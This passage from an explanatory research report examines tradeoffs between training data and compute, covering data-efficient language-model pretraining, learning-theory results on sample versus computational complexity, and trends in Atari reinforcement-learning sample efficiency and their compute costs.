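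The new method was compared with an ensemble of eight separately trained models that made 32 passes each, or 256 in total. The ensemble matched the loss of nanochat trained on about 1 billion tokens. The new method reached the same loss after about 56 passes, a 4.6-fold reduction. The reduction in FLOPs is smaller because each pass took more computation. Both methods run the text through ten of the model's 30 layers five times, but the new method did this throughout training, while the ensemble did it only in the second half. The new method also has to run the previous copy of the model in order to learn from it.

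Allowing for both, the eight separate models took about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and the new method about 1.6 × 10²⁰, or 2.7 times less. The new method still took nearly 30 times as much compute as nanochat would use on 1 billion tokens. Raising the data saving from 10 times to 12.9 times took 960 passes and, by the same count, about 18 times as much compute as the new method had used to reach 10.

Small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in data. Nanochat's loss falls by only 0.08 between 1 billion and 1.4 billion tokens, so an improvement of 0.04 in that range is equivalent to training on about 200 million more tokens. However, the multipliers were similar on practical tests, which makes it less likely that they result only from the shape of the loss curve. On the average of three question-answering benchmarks, the eight-model ensemble had a multiplier of 12.2 and the 960-pass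 version had a multiplier of 16.

In November 2026, Q Labs applied a similar recipe outside ordinary text, to molecules written as strings of characters, DNA from organisms such as plants and animals, and descriptions of crystal structures. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) reports data savings of up to 56-fold for molecules and 24-fold for DNA and for crystals. The baselines were an established model and training recipe in each field: MLM-Scaling for molecules, a scaled-down version of Evo 2 for DNA, and CrystaLLM for crystals. After further training for specific tasks, the Q Labs molecule model also beat NovoMolGen on all eight tasks of a standard benchmark, although NovoMolGen had trained on about 350 times as much data.

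Whether these runs also saved compute depends on how many passes they made over the data. The molecule model applies its middle layers three times, so it executes 32 layers per token with the parameters of 12, about 2.7 times the work of an ordinary model with as many parameters. It would use less compute than that ordinary model reading 56 times as much data once only if it made fewer than about 21 passes. Satheesh and colleagues divide training into 64 cycles. If each cycle lasted two epochs, as in the earlier work on text, the molecule model would make 128 passes and use about six times as much compute as the ordinary model.

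That can still be worthwhile for scientific data. Chemists have to synthesize and test a compound before they can record its properties, and simulating one crystal can take hours on a supercomputer. Satheesh and colleagues count just over two million publicly available crystal structures, so a developer often can't buy 24 times more data at any price.

### Why pay for it with ordinary text?

For ordinary text, the argument for using more compute in place of more data is that compute is growing much faster. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of web text grows by a factor of 1.03 a year, while the compute used for pre-training (the main phase of a language model's training) grows by a factor of 4. At those rates, text would take 78 years to grow tenfold, while compute would grow 30-fold in two and a half years and 170-fold in under four. If both trends continue, replacing data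 with compute will eventually be worthwhile even if it takes as much extra compute as the Slowrun ensemble. A developer who still has unused text of good quality has little reason to do so now.

Developers can also use compute to produce more text, which weakens the assumption that data is fixed. Stern and colleagues tested this with training data that a program generates using simple rules, such as nested brackets or patterns that evolve on a grid. With 100 million tokens of real text and a total of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, using part of the compute to train on such data first always gave a higher loss on real text than using all of it for repeated passes over the real text. When the artificial data was given additional compute, two of the methods helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of real text, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion.

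Kim and colleagues found that training on text written by language models can help. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text and the original tokens. The new model did much better than the one that had written the text, and matched the loss of 3.43 predicted for an infinitely large single model. Generating synthetic text is therefore another way to use more compute to make up for limited data. But if the model that writes the text was trained on trillions of tokens, the new model benefits from them indirectly, so counting only the real tokens in its own training data overstates its data efficiency.

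A second complication is that many developers deliberately train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because small models cost less to run. Kim and colleagues describe current practice as reaching 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. The second row of the first table gives a less extreme example, in which a model half the size needs 48 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, and 1.2 times the training compute.

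For a developer in that position, the first reductions in data would also reduce training compute. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, instead of a 0.25-billion-parameter model on 286 billion tokens, cuts data 14-fold and training compute 3.6-fold. But each answer from the larger model takes four times as much compute. If users ask enough questions, the smaller model uses less compute overall, even though it takes more to train.

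### Do people learn from less data with less compute?

People learn language from far less text than frontier models do. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Kim and colleagues gave their models about that much text. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much.

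Patel argues that larger models can't close this gap. Using the Chinchilla law, he calculates that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about 10-fold. The law's original published constants give about 8.5-fold and the corrected ones about 7-fold, so his point holds, but only for models trained in the usual way. Repetition, stronger weight decay and ensembles change the law itself, as shown by the exponent of 1.02 in Kim and colleagues' formula, compared with 0.35 in the Chinchilla law. But the savings measured on text so far are closer to 10-fold than to 50,000-fold.

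One reader, replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, objected that loss is an unfair measure because people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token. This is a serious problem for the 50,000-fold figure, because there is no agreed level of performance at which to compare people with language models. Comparing people and machines on practical skills avoids part of this problem. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and he estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. This ratio is also rough, because he doesn't show how he converts those years into driving data.

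If people do need less data, they may also need less compute, whereas language models that save data through repetition and ensembles use more. Patel estimates that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) and that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse uses as much compute per token as a parameter, a person uses 20 times as much compute per token as a model. But if the person learns from 200 million tokens and the model from, say, 50 trillion, the person's total compute is still 12,500 times lower. If the model uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, the person's total is 1,250 times lower.

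This comparison leaves out most of what a brain does, such as processing sights and sounds and perhaps going over the same experience many times in memory. Patel suggests that sensory input would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the advantage in compute shrinks from 12,500-fold to 25-fold. If only a tenth of the model's parameters are active, it shrinks to 2.5-fold, which is too small to mean much because nobody knows how many FLOPs a synapse is equivalent to.

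## Does learning theory show that the two differ in principle?

Learning theory shows that the two differ in principle, although most of the proofs rest on unproved assumptions. A set of examples can contain enough information to determine the right answer even when no fast method can find it from those examples. For some problems, fast methods need many more examples, so a learner with more data can use far less compute. Extra data never raises the compute that the best method needs, because the learner can ignore it. Learning theory has more extreme cases of the tradeoff between data and compute than language models, where developers can use fewer parameters if they train on more tokens.

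### Finding ten bits among a thousand

Suppose each example is a string of 1,000 random bits with a label. The label is the parity of 10 particular bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The labels contain no errors, and the learner has to find which 10 positions determine the label.

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 positions out of 1,000. A wrong choice correctly predicts the label of a random example half the time, so each example rules out about half of the wrong choices that remain. After 100 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits them all is about 1 in 5 million.

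So 100 examples almost always determine the answer, but finding it can take a lot of computation. A computer that tested a billion choices a second would need about 8 million years to test them all. A "meet-in-the-middle" search is much faster because it works with sets of five positions, and there are only about 8 × 10¹² of those. For each set, the learner calculates the parity of those five bits in every example and stores the results as a 100-bit string. It then looks for two strings that add up to the labels (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0). The strings alone would fill about 100 terabytes. Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015), in *On learning k-parities with and without noise*, report that the fastest known method for so few examples takes about as long as this search.

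With slightly more than 1,000 examples, the learner can solve for the answer directly instead of searching. Each position gets an unknown that is 1 if the position matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then a linear equation, because the unknowns at the positions where the string has a 1 must add up to the label. Gaussian elimination, which combines equations to remove one unknown at a time, solves D equations in n unknowns in about D × n² steps, according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). For 1,020 examples that is about 10⁹ steps, which takes an ordinary computer seconds at most. The chance that more than one solution fits is about one in a million.

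Using 100 examples instead of 1,020 therefore cuts the data tenfold but raises the compute at least 8,000-fold, even if handling each set of five positions takes only one step.

Elimination needs so many examples because it doesn't use the fact that only 10 positions matter. With 100 equations in 1,000 unknowns, at least 2⁹⁰⁰ solutions fit, and elimination returns one of them. Klivans and Servedio point out in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* that this solution can include as many positions as there are equations, however few matter.

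Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe one intermediate method, by Buhrman, García-Soriano and Matsliah, that divides the positions into groups. The learner guesses which 10 groups contain the relevant positions, runs elimination on those groups alone, and repeats this for every possible guess. The rows below for 700 and 870 examples are rough estimates for this method.

| Examples | Method | Work |
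|---|---|---|
| 100 | Test every set of 10 positions | 2.6 × 10²³ sets |
| 100 | Meet in the middle | 8 × 10¹² sets of five |
| 700 | Elimination on 10 of 15 groups | about 10¹² steps |
| 870 | Elimination on 10 of 12 groups | about 4 × 10¹⁰ steps |
| 1,020 | Elimination on all positions | about 10⁹ steps |

Nobody has proved that the low-data rows have to require so much computation. Klivans and Servedio found a fast method that needs a number of examples growing as n^0.9 instead of n when 10 positions matter. It is an open problem whether a fast method could work with close to the minimum number of examples even as the number of relevant positions grows.

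The exchange also depends on the labels being correct. Elimination combines hundreds of equations, so one wrong label can spoil the solution. If 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that 1,000 random examples are all correct is about 10⁻⁴⁶. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that even with unlimited examples, every known method for noisy labels takes time that grows as n to a power proportional to the number of relevant positions.

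### Hiding a key in the data

To prove that a gap exists, theorists have to rule out every fast method, including those that nobody has invented yet. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997), in *Computational Sample Complexity*, did this for problems that they designed for the purpose. They distinguish two quantities:

- The *information-theoretic sample complexity* of a problem is the number of examples a learner needs if it has unlimited time.
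- The *computational sample complexity* is the number it needs if it has to finish in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Decatur and colleagues proved that the gap between the number of examples needed with polynomial time and with unlimited time can be as large as any polynomial. For any polynomial p(n) that is at least n, they constructed a problem for which a learner with unlimited time needs only about n/ε examples, while a polynomial-time learner needs about p(n)/ε. Both learners must reduce their error rate to a target ε with a probability of 90%.

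Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Servedio (1998), in *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning*, used the same kind of assumption to find gaps in much simpler problems, and his construction is easier to follow.

In Servedio's problems, a secret key determines the label of every example. Each useful example contains the entire key in encrypted form, and its label reveals one bit of an unencrypted version. A learner with unlimited time can break the encryption and recover the key from a single useful example. A fast learner has to collect the unencrypted bits one at a time, and it can't guess the rest after seeing a few. The unencrypted version uses an error-correcting code, so anyone who knows most of the bits can reconstruct the others. A fast learner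 that predicted the labels well from only a few examples could therefore recover the key, which would break the encryption.

The learner has to discover *decision lists*, which are chains of the form "if this bit is 1, answer 0; otherwise, if that bit is 0, answer 1", and so on. With unlimited time, about 1/ε examples are enough. A polynomial-time learner needs almost n/ε examples, or about n³/ε if each condition can involve up to three bits.

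### A less artificial problem

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) call constructions that put encrypted keys inside the rule to be learned very synthetic and of almost no practical interest. In *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, they proved a gap for a problem that resembles real ones, such as predicting from a short search query whether someone will click on an advertisement.

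The classifier, called a halfspace, gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and answers yes if the total is high enough. Each example contains at most three of n possible words. The learner only has to come within ε of the lowest error rate that any halfspace can achieve, which may be above zero. With unlimited time, about n/ε² examples are enough.

A simple fast method is to store the most common label for every possible combination of three words in a table, instead of learning a halfspace, but this takes about n³/ε² examples. Daniely and colleagues found a better fast method that needs about n²/ε². For n = 1,000 words and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million examples, compared with the 100,000 that suffice with unlimited computing time.

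Daniely and colleagues also showed that no polynomial-time method can learn from only about n/ε² examples if a conjecture about logical formulas is true. Each formula is a long list of conditions, and each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. A random formula with enough conditions is almost certainly impossible to satisfy. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time method can reliably certify this when the number of conditions is proportional to the number of statements. Daniely and colleagues turn each formula into a set of examples that some halfspace can classify well only if the formula is close to satisfiable. A fast learner that needed few examples could then tell satisfiable formulas from random ones, which would contradict the conjecture.

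A stronger version of the conjecture rules out fast learning with up to n^1.499/ε² examples. The argument can't go much further, because there is a known fast method for certifying random formulas with about n^1.5 conditions or more. Whether fast learning is possible with between n^1.5/ε² and n²/ε² examples is an open question. The gap also depends on the details of the problem. If each example contains at most two words, a fast learner needs hardly more data than one with unlimited computing time, and if some halfspace classifies every example correctly, learning is easy.

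### Training faster on more examples

More data can also speed up the training of support vector machines, a widely used method, and showing this requires no unproved conjecture. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to separate two classes by a wide margin. In *SVM Optimization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008) studied how the training time needed to reach a fixed error on new examples changes as the training set grows.

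They divide the error into three parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best classifier that the method allows. The *estimation error* arises because a limited training set is an imperfect guide to new examples. The *optimization error* arises because training stops before finding the best fit to the training set. When there is barely enough data, the first two parts take up almost all of the permitted error, so training has to continue until the optimization error is close to zero. A larger training set lowers the estimation error, which allows more optimization error, so training can stop earlier.

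This saves time only if more data doesn't make each training step slower. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro used a program called PEGASOS, which looks at one example per step. Their bound on its training time can be rearranged as

T ≈ T∞ / (1 − √(D₀/D))²

where D is the number of training examples, D₀ the smallest number with which the target is reachable, and T∞ the time with unlimited data. With 10% more data than the minimum, the bound is about 460 times T∞. With twice the minimum it is 12 times T∞, and with four times the minimum it is 4 times T∞. The bound ignores constant and logarithmic factors, so it describes the shape of the curve better than actual training times.

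Experiments on news articles and forest cover data confirmed the shape. Near the minimum amount of data, 10–20% more data reduced training time about fivefold. In the identity C = D(g + r·f), this means r, the average number of times training uses each example, fell about sixfold. On the forest data, about four times as much data reduced training time tenfold. The target errors were only slightly above the lowest error the full datasets allowed, and the benefit shrinks once data is plentiful.

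Other programs for training the same classifier behaved differently. SVM-Light took about 23 minutes to reach the target on 330,000 news articles and 4.4 hours on 700,000, because each of its steps takes longer when the training set is larger. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro also say that extra data can't help when one pass over the data already comes close to the best fit, because there are no repeated passes to save.

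### Have recent results changed the bounds?

A 2025 theorem gave stronger support for the gaps, but the assumption behind one version of it failed in 2026. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) replaces the encrypted key with a logical formula that is hard to solve. Each useful example contains the formula and one bit of an encoded solution. A learner with unlimited time can solve the formula from one useful example, while a fast learner collects about n bits of the solution instead.

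This proof assumes only that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Under that assumption, a learner with about n examples can learn in about n steps, but any learner that uses only about log n examples needs more than polynomial time.

Blanc and colleagues also explain why such gaps are hard to prove outright. If a fast randomized method could solve all such puzzles, then for almost every class of rules that theorists commonly study, fast learners would need at most a constant factor more data than learners with unlimited computing time. Proving such a gap for one of these classes without unproven assumptions would therefore settle an open question closely related to P versus NP.

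The sharper version of their theorem assumed the exponential time hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve these formulas grows exponentially with n. In that case, a learner with a small enough fraction of n examples would need exponential time, and a constant factor more data would reduce this to about n steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs that the hypothesis is false. The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), ignoring constants. Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

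The gap may be almost as large as before, because the general theorem also works with weaker assumptions. For example, the new algorithm doesn't rule out that solving the formulas takes 2^(n^0.9) steps. If solving them does take that long, learners with up to about n^0.9 examples still need time exponential in a power of n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it has no practical effect for now. The algorithm also takes more than polynomial time, so it doesn't contradict P ≠ NP or the conjecture that Daniely and colleagues used.

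Elimination, the fast way to learn parities, has become faster in theory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from October, includes a way to multiply n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Elimination can use this method, which reduces its time from n³ to about n^2.25 for very large n. The list includes no faster way to learn parities from few examples. However, it includes an algorithm for subset sum, the problem of choosing numbers that add up to a given total, that takes 2^(0.49n) steps, compared with 2^(0.5n) for a meet-in-the-middle search. A faster algorithm could similarly replace the best known method for learning parities from few examples.

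### Why this is hard to apply to neural networks

These theorems concern problems that researchers chose because they could prove something about them, and none covers ordinary text, photographs or video games. "Polynomial time" is also a much coarser measure than a FLOP count. If the number of relevant positions stays at 10, even the meet-in-the-middle search counts as polynomial, because its work grows as n⁵.

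Neural networks may also be unable to use the shortcuts that make extra data valuable. Theorists often model the training of these networks with *statistical queries*, which give a learner approximate averages over many examples but never an individual example. According to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the number of samples such a learner needs to learn a 10-bit parity grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the string's length. Doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 bits would multiply that minimum by 512, whereas elimination would need about twice as many examples.

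## How fast has sample efficiency on Atari games improved?

Dorner estimated in 2021, from the published results of 13 agents, that sample efficiency on Atari games doubled about every 10 to 18 months between 2015 and 2019, depending on the score that agents had to reach. Improvement continued at the faster end of that range with agents released in 2021 and 2023, at least for reaching DQN's level of play. Since then, researchers have mostly reported how well agents score after a fixed amount of play, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

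### The benchmark

The games run in the Arcade Learning Environment, a simulator of the Atari 2600 console. An agent sees the same screen images, or frames, as a human player and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. The console shows 60 frames a second, but one copy of the simulator can produce more than 6,000. DQN's developers used seven games in 2013 and 49 in 2015, and most of the ambitious projects since then have used 57.

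Games have different scoring systems, so researchers convert each result to a human-normalized score:

(agent's score − score of random play) / (human score − score of random play)

The human scores come from professional testers who practised each game for about two hours. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports that its agent, BBF, scored 370.6 in Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and the tester scored 30.5. This gives BBF a human-normalized score of 1,281%. In Private Eye, where random play scores 24.9 and the tester scored 69,571, BBF scored 40.5, which is a human-normalized score of 0.02%.

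A few games like Breakout can dominate an average, so Dorner uses the median over the 57 games. However, the median doesn't change when an agent improves only on its worst games. It can rise well above 100%, since human world records have a median of 4,400% on the same scale.

### Counting the frames needed to match an older agent

To measure progress, Dorner chose an older agent as a baseline and looked at the training curves that later papers had published, which show how an agent's score rises as it plays. The point where a curve first reaches the baseline's score gives the number of frames the newer agent needed. (Agents usually act on every fourth frame, so 200 million frames are 50 million steps. Counting steps instead would give the same doubling times.)

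For the date of each new result, Dorner recorded the fewest frames any agent had needed so far, even if the new agent hadn't improved on that record. An exponential curve fitted to these records gives the doubling time of sample efficiency. Repeating the old record in these cases means that periods without progress count too, and it reduces the influence of a single unusual result.

The doubling time was 11 months for matching DQN. For three stronger baselines it was:

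- 10 months for Double DQN, which corrects DQN's habit of overestimating how much reward its actions will bring.
- 15 months for Dueling DQN, which estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds.
- 18 months for C51, which predicts the whole range of possible future rewards instead of only their average.

At 11 months per doubling, the number of frames needed falls almost tenfold every three years. At 18 months it falls fourfold.

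Progress was uneven. Agents barely improved in 2016, but C51's approach led to a series of better agents in 2017 and 2018. Dorner suggests that a breakthrough makes new easy improvements possible, which researchers then use up.

Dorner also measured progress in continuous control, where an agent moves a simulated body by setting the forces on its joints. When agents received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, doubling times ranged from 5 to 24 months and averaged 11. They depended heavily on the target score. For a one-legged hopper, the doubling time was 24 months for a score of 1,000 and 8 months for a score of 3,000. When agents had to learn from images, doubling times ranged from 4 to 9 months and averaged 5. These image-based figures are less reliable because the tasks only appeared in 2018 and the developers of several later agents were aiming specifically for sample efficiency.

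### More efficient agents, but more frames

Better sample efficiency didn't lead researchers to use less data. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest number of frames that any project used per game rose from 200 million to 90 billion, doubling about every 7 months. In real time, that is an increase from 38.6 days of play to 47.6 years. (Dorner's paper gives the first figure as 38.6 hours, but 200 million frames at 60 a second take 38.6 days, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) gives almost the same number of days.)

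The best median score doubled about every 12 months when agents could use any number of frames, and about every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Since progress was about twice as fast without the limit, Dorner attributes roughly half of the progress without it to using more data. The other half came from better algorithms and more compute. The split is approximate because each trend rests on only a few record-breaking agents.

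These doubling times describe scores, and a higher score at 200 million frames doesn't always mean better sample efficiency. LASER, an agent from 2019, scored well at 200 million frames, but its score rose so evenly during training that it didn't reach older agents' scores in fewer frames than the previous best. MuZero, also from 2019, reached a median score of 731% with 200 million frames, but it is missing from the efficiency estimates because Dorner couldn't obtain its training curves. If MuZero also reached older agents' scores in fewer frames than any agent before it, those estimates understate how fast sample efficiency improved.

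### How reliable are the doubling times?

The fitting method has little effect on the estimate for DQN but a very large effect on the one for C51. Dorner tried three alternative methods. One uses only the dates when the record improved. The other two treat the record as a continuous line over time, ending either at the last result in the data or in August 2020.

| Baseline | Main method (months) | Improvements only | Continuous, to last result | Continuous, to August 2020 |
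|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14 | 13.8 | 17 |
| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 25.6 | 42.6 |

The record for matching C51 improved only once in three years. Estimated progress is extremely fast when the years without improvement are left out of the fit and almost zero when they are all included, so the 18-month figure is closer to a guess than a measurement. The choice of end date also matters for the other baselines, because the best result on the full set of games had not changed since 2018. Extending the series to August 2020 added about two months to the estimate for DQN.

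The training curves are also noisy, and Dorner counts the first time a curve reaches the target, so a brief lucky spike can set a record that lasts for years. Papers evaluated their agents in different ways, a problem that *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) had already documented. The curves also rarely reached the best scores reported in the same papers. This shortfall was second largest for DQN, which may have made DQN too easy to match and progress look faster than it was.

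A bigger problem is that Dorner couldn't retrain the old agents with better settings. In the early years, researchers mostly wanted high final scores and could easily generate simulated frames. An agent tuned for its score after 200 million frames may learn slowly at first, even if the same algorithm could learn quickly with other settings. In 2019 and 2020, two groups took Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combines six improvements to DQN, and tuned it for small amounts of data, mainly by making more learning updates per frame. They kept the algorithm nearly the same, but its sample efficiency on a smaller set of games rose more than tenfold. At 11 months per doubling, a tenfold gain would take about three years.

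Dorner doubts that researchers' growing interest in sample efficiency explains much of the trend up to 2019. If it did, the earliest agents should have needed many more frames than the fitted curve suggests, and they didn't. This is weak evidence, though, because there are so few agents.

In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) retrained older agents on 400,000 frames and found that they ranked differently than they had at 200 million. With the smaller amount of data, Dueling DQN did much better than C51 and two of C51's successors. It also scored 15% higher than one version of DrQ, a 2020 agent designed for small amounts of data, and only 11% lower than another. Many papers on learning from little data had left Dueling DQN out of their comparisons because newer agents beat it at 200 million frames.

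Korkmaz attributes the reversal to how much an agent has to learn. Predicting the whole range of future rewards takes more data than predicting their average, so it helps only in long training runs. For a simplified class of problems, Korkmaz also proves that a simpler model can do better when data is scarce and worse when it is plentiful. These results don't directly change Dorner's estimates for 2015 to 2019, which concern agents that trained for many millions of frames. But they mean some of the apparent progress at 400,000 frames came from comparing new agents with unsuitable older ones.

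### Did later agents stay on the trend?

If DQN needed 200 million frames in February 2015 and sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, then 99 months later, in May 2023, an agent should have needed

200 million / 2^(99/11) = 200 million / 2⁹ ≈ 390,000 frames

That month, Schwarzer and colleagues released BBF, which passed human level on a set of 26 games after 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. If sample efficiency had doubled every 18 months, reaching human level by then would still have taken 4.4 million frames, 11 times as many as BBF used.

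The agreement with the 11-month trend is closer than it should be, because the two numbers measure different things. The trend is about matching DQN's median score on 57 games. BBF passed human level on 26 games by interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of all results across games and training runs. Its interquartile mean was 104.5%, but its median was 91.7%, slightly below the 96% that *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports for DQN after 200 million frames.

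Ye and colleagues' agent, EfficientZero, had already passed human level in 2021, with a median score of 109% of human performance after 400,000 frames. The 11-month trend predicted that this would take 1.2 million frames at that date, so EfficientZero was about three times as sample-efficient as predicted.

The 26 games are also easier than the full set. Researchers chose them for the "Atari 100k" benchmark, which limits agents to 100,000 steps (400,000 frames), and left out games that require advanced exploration or memory. Easier games make human level easier to reach, but they don't necessarily make DQN easier to match, because DQN also does better on them. Schwarzer and colleagues tested this by training BBF on 55 games, in a simulator that repeated the previous action a quarter of the time so that agents couldn't rely on memorized sequences. BBF roughly matched DQN with one five-hundredth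 of the data, both on the 26 games and on the other 29.

This is the closest to a repeat of Dorner's test, and it gives a doubling time of 11 months. But the same paper describes BBF as matching what DQN achieved after 256 hours of play, which is only about 55 million frames. On that basis, BBF used about 140 times less data than DQN, and the doubling time was about 14 months.

Published results allow a few more comparisons of this kind. The doubling time in each row of the table is the number of months between the two agents divided by the number of times the data requirement halved.

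| Target | Agents compared | Reduction in data | Months apart | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's median, 26 games | DQN and EfficientZero | 500-fold | 81 | 9 |
| DQN's interquartile mean, 55 games | DQN and BBF | about 500-fold | 99 | 11 |
| Rainbow's interquartile mean after 80 million frames, 55 games | Rainbow and BBF | 20-fold | 67 | 16 |
| Human level in each of 57 games | Agent57 and its 2022 successor | 63-fold on average | 30 | 5 |

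The third row, which uses a version of BBF trained for 4 million frames, suggests that progress was slower for a target stronger than DQN. Dorner also found slower progress with Dueling DQN and C51 as targets.

The last row shows much faster progress on the hardest version of the task. Agent57, from March 2020, was the first agent to pass human level in all 57 games, but it used an enormous amount of data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that did the same within 390 million frames. Progress may have been so fast because Agent57's developers wanted to pass human level in every game, however many frames it took, which left a lot of room for improvement.

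Each of the four comparisons depends on only two agents, and in most of them only the newer agent's developers were trying to save data. If better tuning accounts for a factor of ten in the 500-fold reduction between DQN and BBF, as it did for Rainbow, the remaining 50-fold reduction over 99 months would mean that sample efficiency doubled about every 18 months. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how many frames a well-tuned DQN would need.

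### Has progress slowed since 2021?

If the 11-month trend had continued, an agent in November 2026 would need only about 28,000 frames, or less than eight minutes of play, to match DQN. No published result is close to that, but researchers have mostly not been looking for one. They still train agents for 400,000 frames and try to raise the score.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports a median of 129% on the 26 games with that much data. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an agent with a higher median and interquartile mean than BBF, but a lower median than EfficientZero V2. The table compares these agents with earlier ones, including SimPLe, one of the first to do reasonably well with so little data, and SPR, which learns partly by predicting what it will see next.

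| Agent | Year | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 14% | – |
| Rainbow, tuned for little data | 2019 | 19% | 18% |
| SPR | 2020 | 40% | 34% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 109% | 102% |
| BBF | 2023 | 92% | 105% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 129% | – |
| Stabilized Q-learning agent | 2026 | 105% | 107% |

The best median score rose more than fivefold between 2019 and 2021, but by less than a fifth between 2021 and 2024. The interquartile mean has barely changed since 2021. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox combined five copies of BBF and raised its interquartile mean from 84% to 96%, using fewer learning updates per step than BBF uses in its best-performing setup. They expect more updates to improve the result further, but lacked the compute to check.

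Scores alone don't measure how much sample efficiency has changed, so this apparent slowdown may not be real. EfficientZero V2 must have passed DQN's median before 400,000 frames, and the earlier it did, the larger the gain in sample efficiency. Finding that point would require reading it off the training curves, as Dorner did for the earlier agents.

The remaining room for improvement is also mostly in games that are hard for agents. BBF beat the human tester in 12 of the 26 games, and EfficientZero did so in 14. Higher scores in those games do little to improve either measure. In Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scored 99.8, compared with the tester's 69,571. An agent can't learn which actions bring rewards if it almost never finds any, and two hours of play may be too little to find them without a much better way of exploring.

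Agents can now reach DQN's typical level of play with 500 times less data, but researchers still use as many frames as DQN did to make progress on the hardest games. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained their agent for 200 million frames on each of ten games that require difficult exploration or long-term planning. The agent invents its own skills, such as crossing a room, and can choose a skill as a single action. It set new records among agents that learn from a single stream of play, with the largest gains in games such as Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge.

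Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate of the trend. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research progress, uses Dorner's figure of 11 months and gives the period as 2015 to 2019. Ho and colleagues summarize Dorner's results as doubling times of 5 to 18 months, but the full range across Atari and continuous control is about 4 to 24 months.

The exponential trend also has to end, because no agent can learn from less than one sample. For one of the continuous-control tasks, making a simulated figure walk, Dorner calculated that the trend would reach a single sample by about 2027. On Atari games, if sample efficiency kept doubling every 11 months, an agent would need only a single frame to match DQN in 2040. Progress would have to slow well before then, because an agent needs to see some of a game to learn how it responds to the agent's actions.

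## Did learning Atari games from fewer frames take less compute?

Learning Atari games from fewer frames sometimes took less compute. Between 2015 and 2018, most agents used nearly the same network and made the same number of learning updates per frame, so those that needed fewer frames probably also needed less compute. From 2019, developers who wanted agents to learn from very little play increased the number of updates per frame by a factor of 4 to 64, which cancelled much or all of the compute saving. BBF, the 2023 agent that matches DQN with 500 times fewer frames, probably took at least as many FLOPs as DQN. But some later agents learned from less data and took less compute than the agents before them.

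### What more updates per step save and cost

Rybkin and colleagues measured the exchange between data and compute on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a jointed body walk. They didn't test Atari games, but they used the same general type of agent, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. They set a target score for each task, varied the replay ratio s, and recorded how many steps the agent needed. The results fit the formula

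D(s) = Dmin + (b/s)^a

Dmin is the number of steps the agent needs however often it trains on each one. The second term is the additional data it needs because it makes only s updates per step. Compute is

C(s) = 10 · N · B(s) · s · D(s)

where N is the number of parameters, B(s) is the best batch size for that replay ratio, and 10 is the number of FLOPs per parameter for each use of a step.

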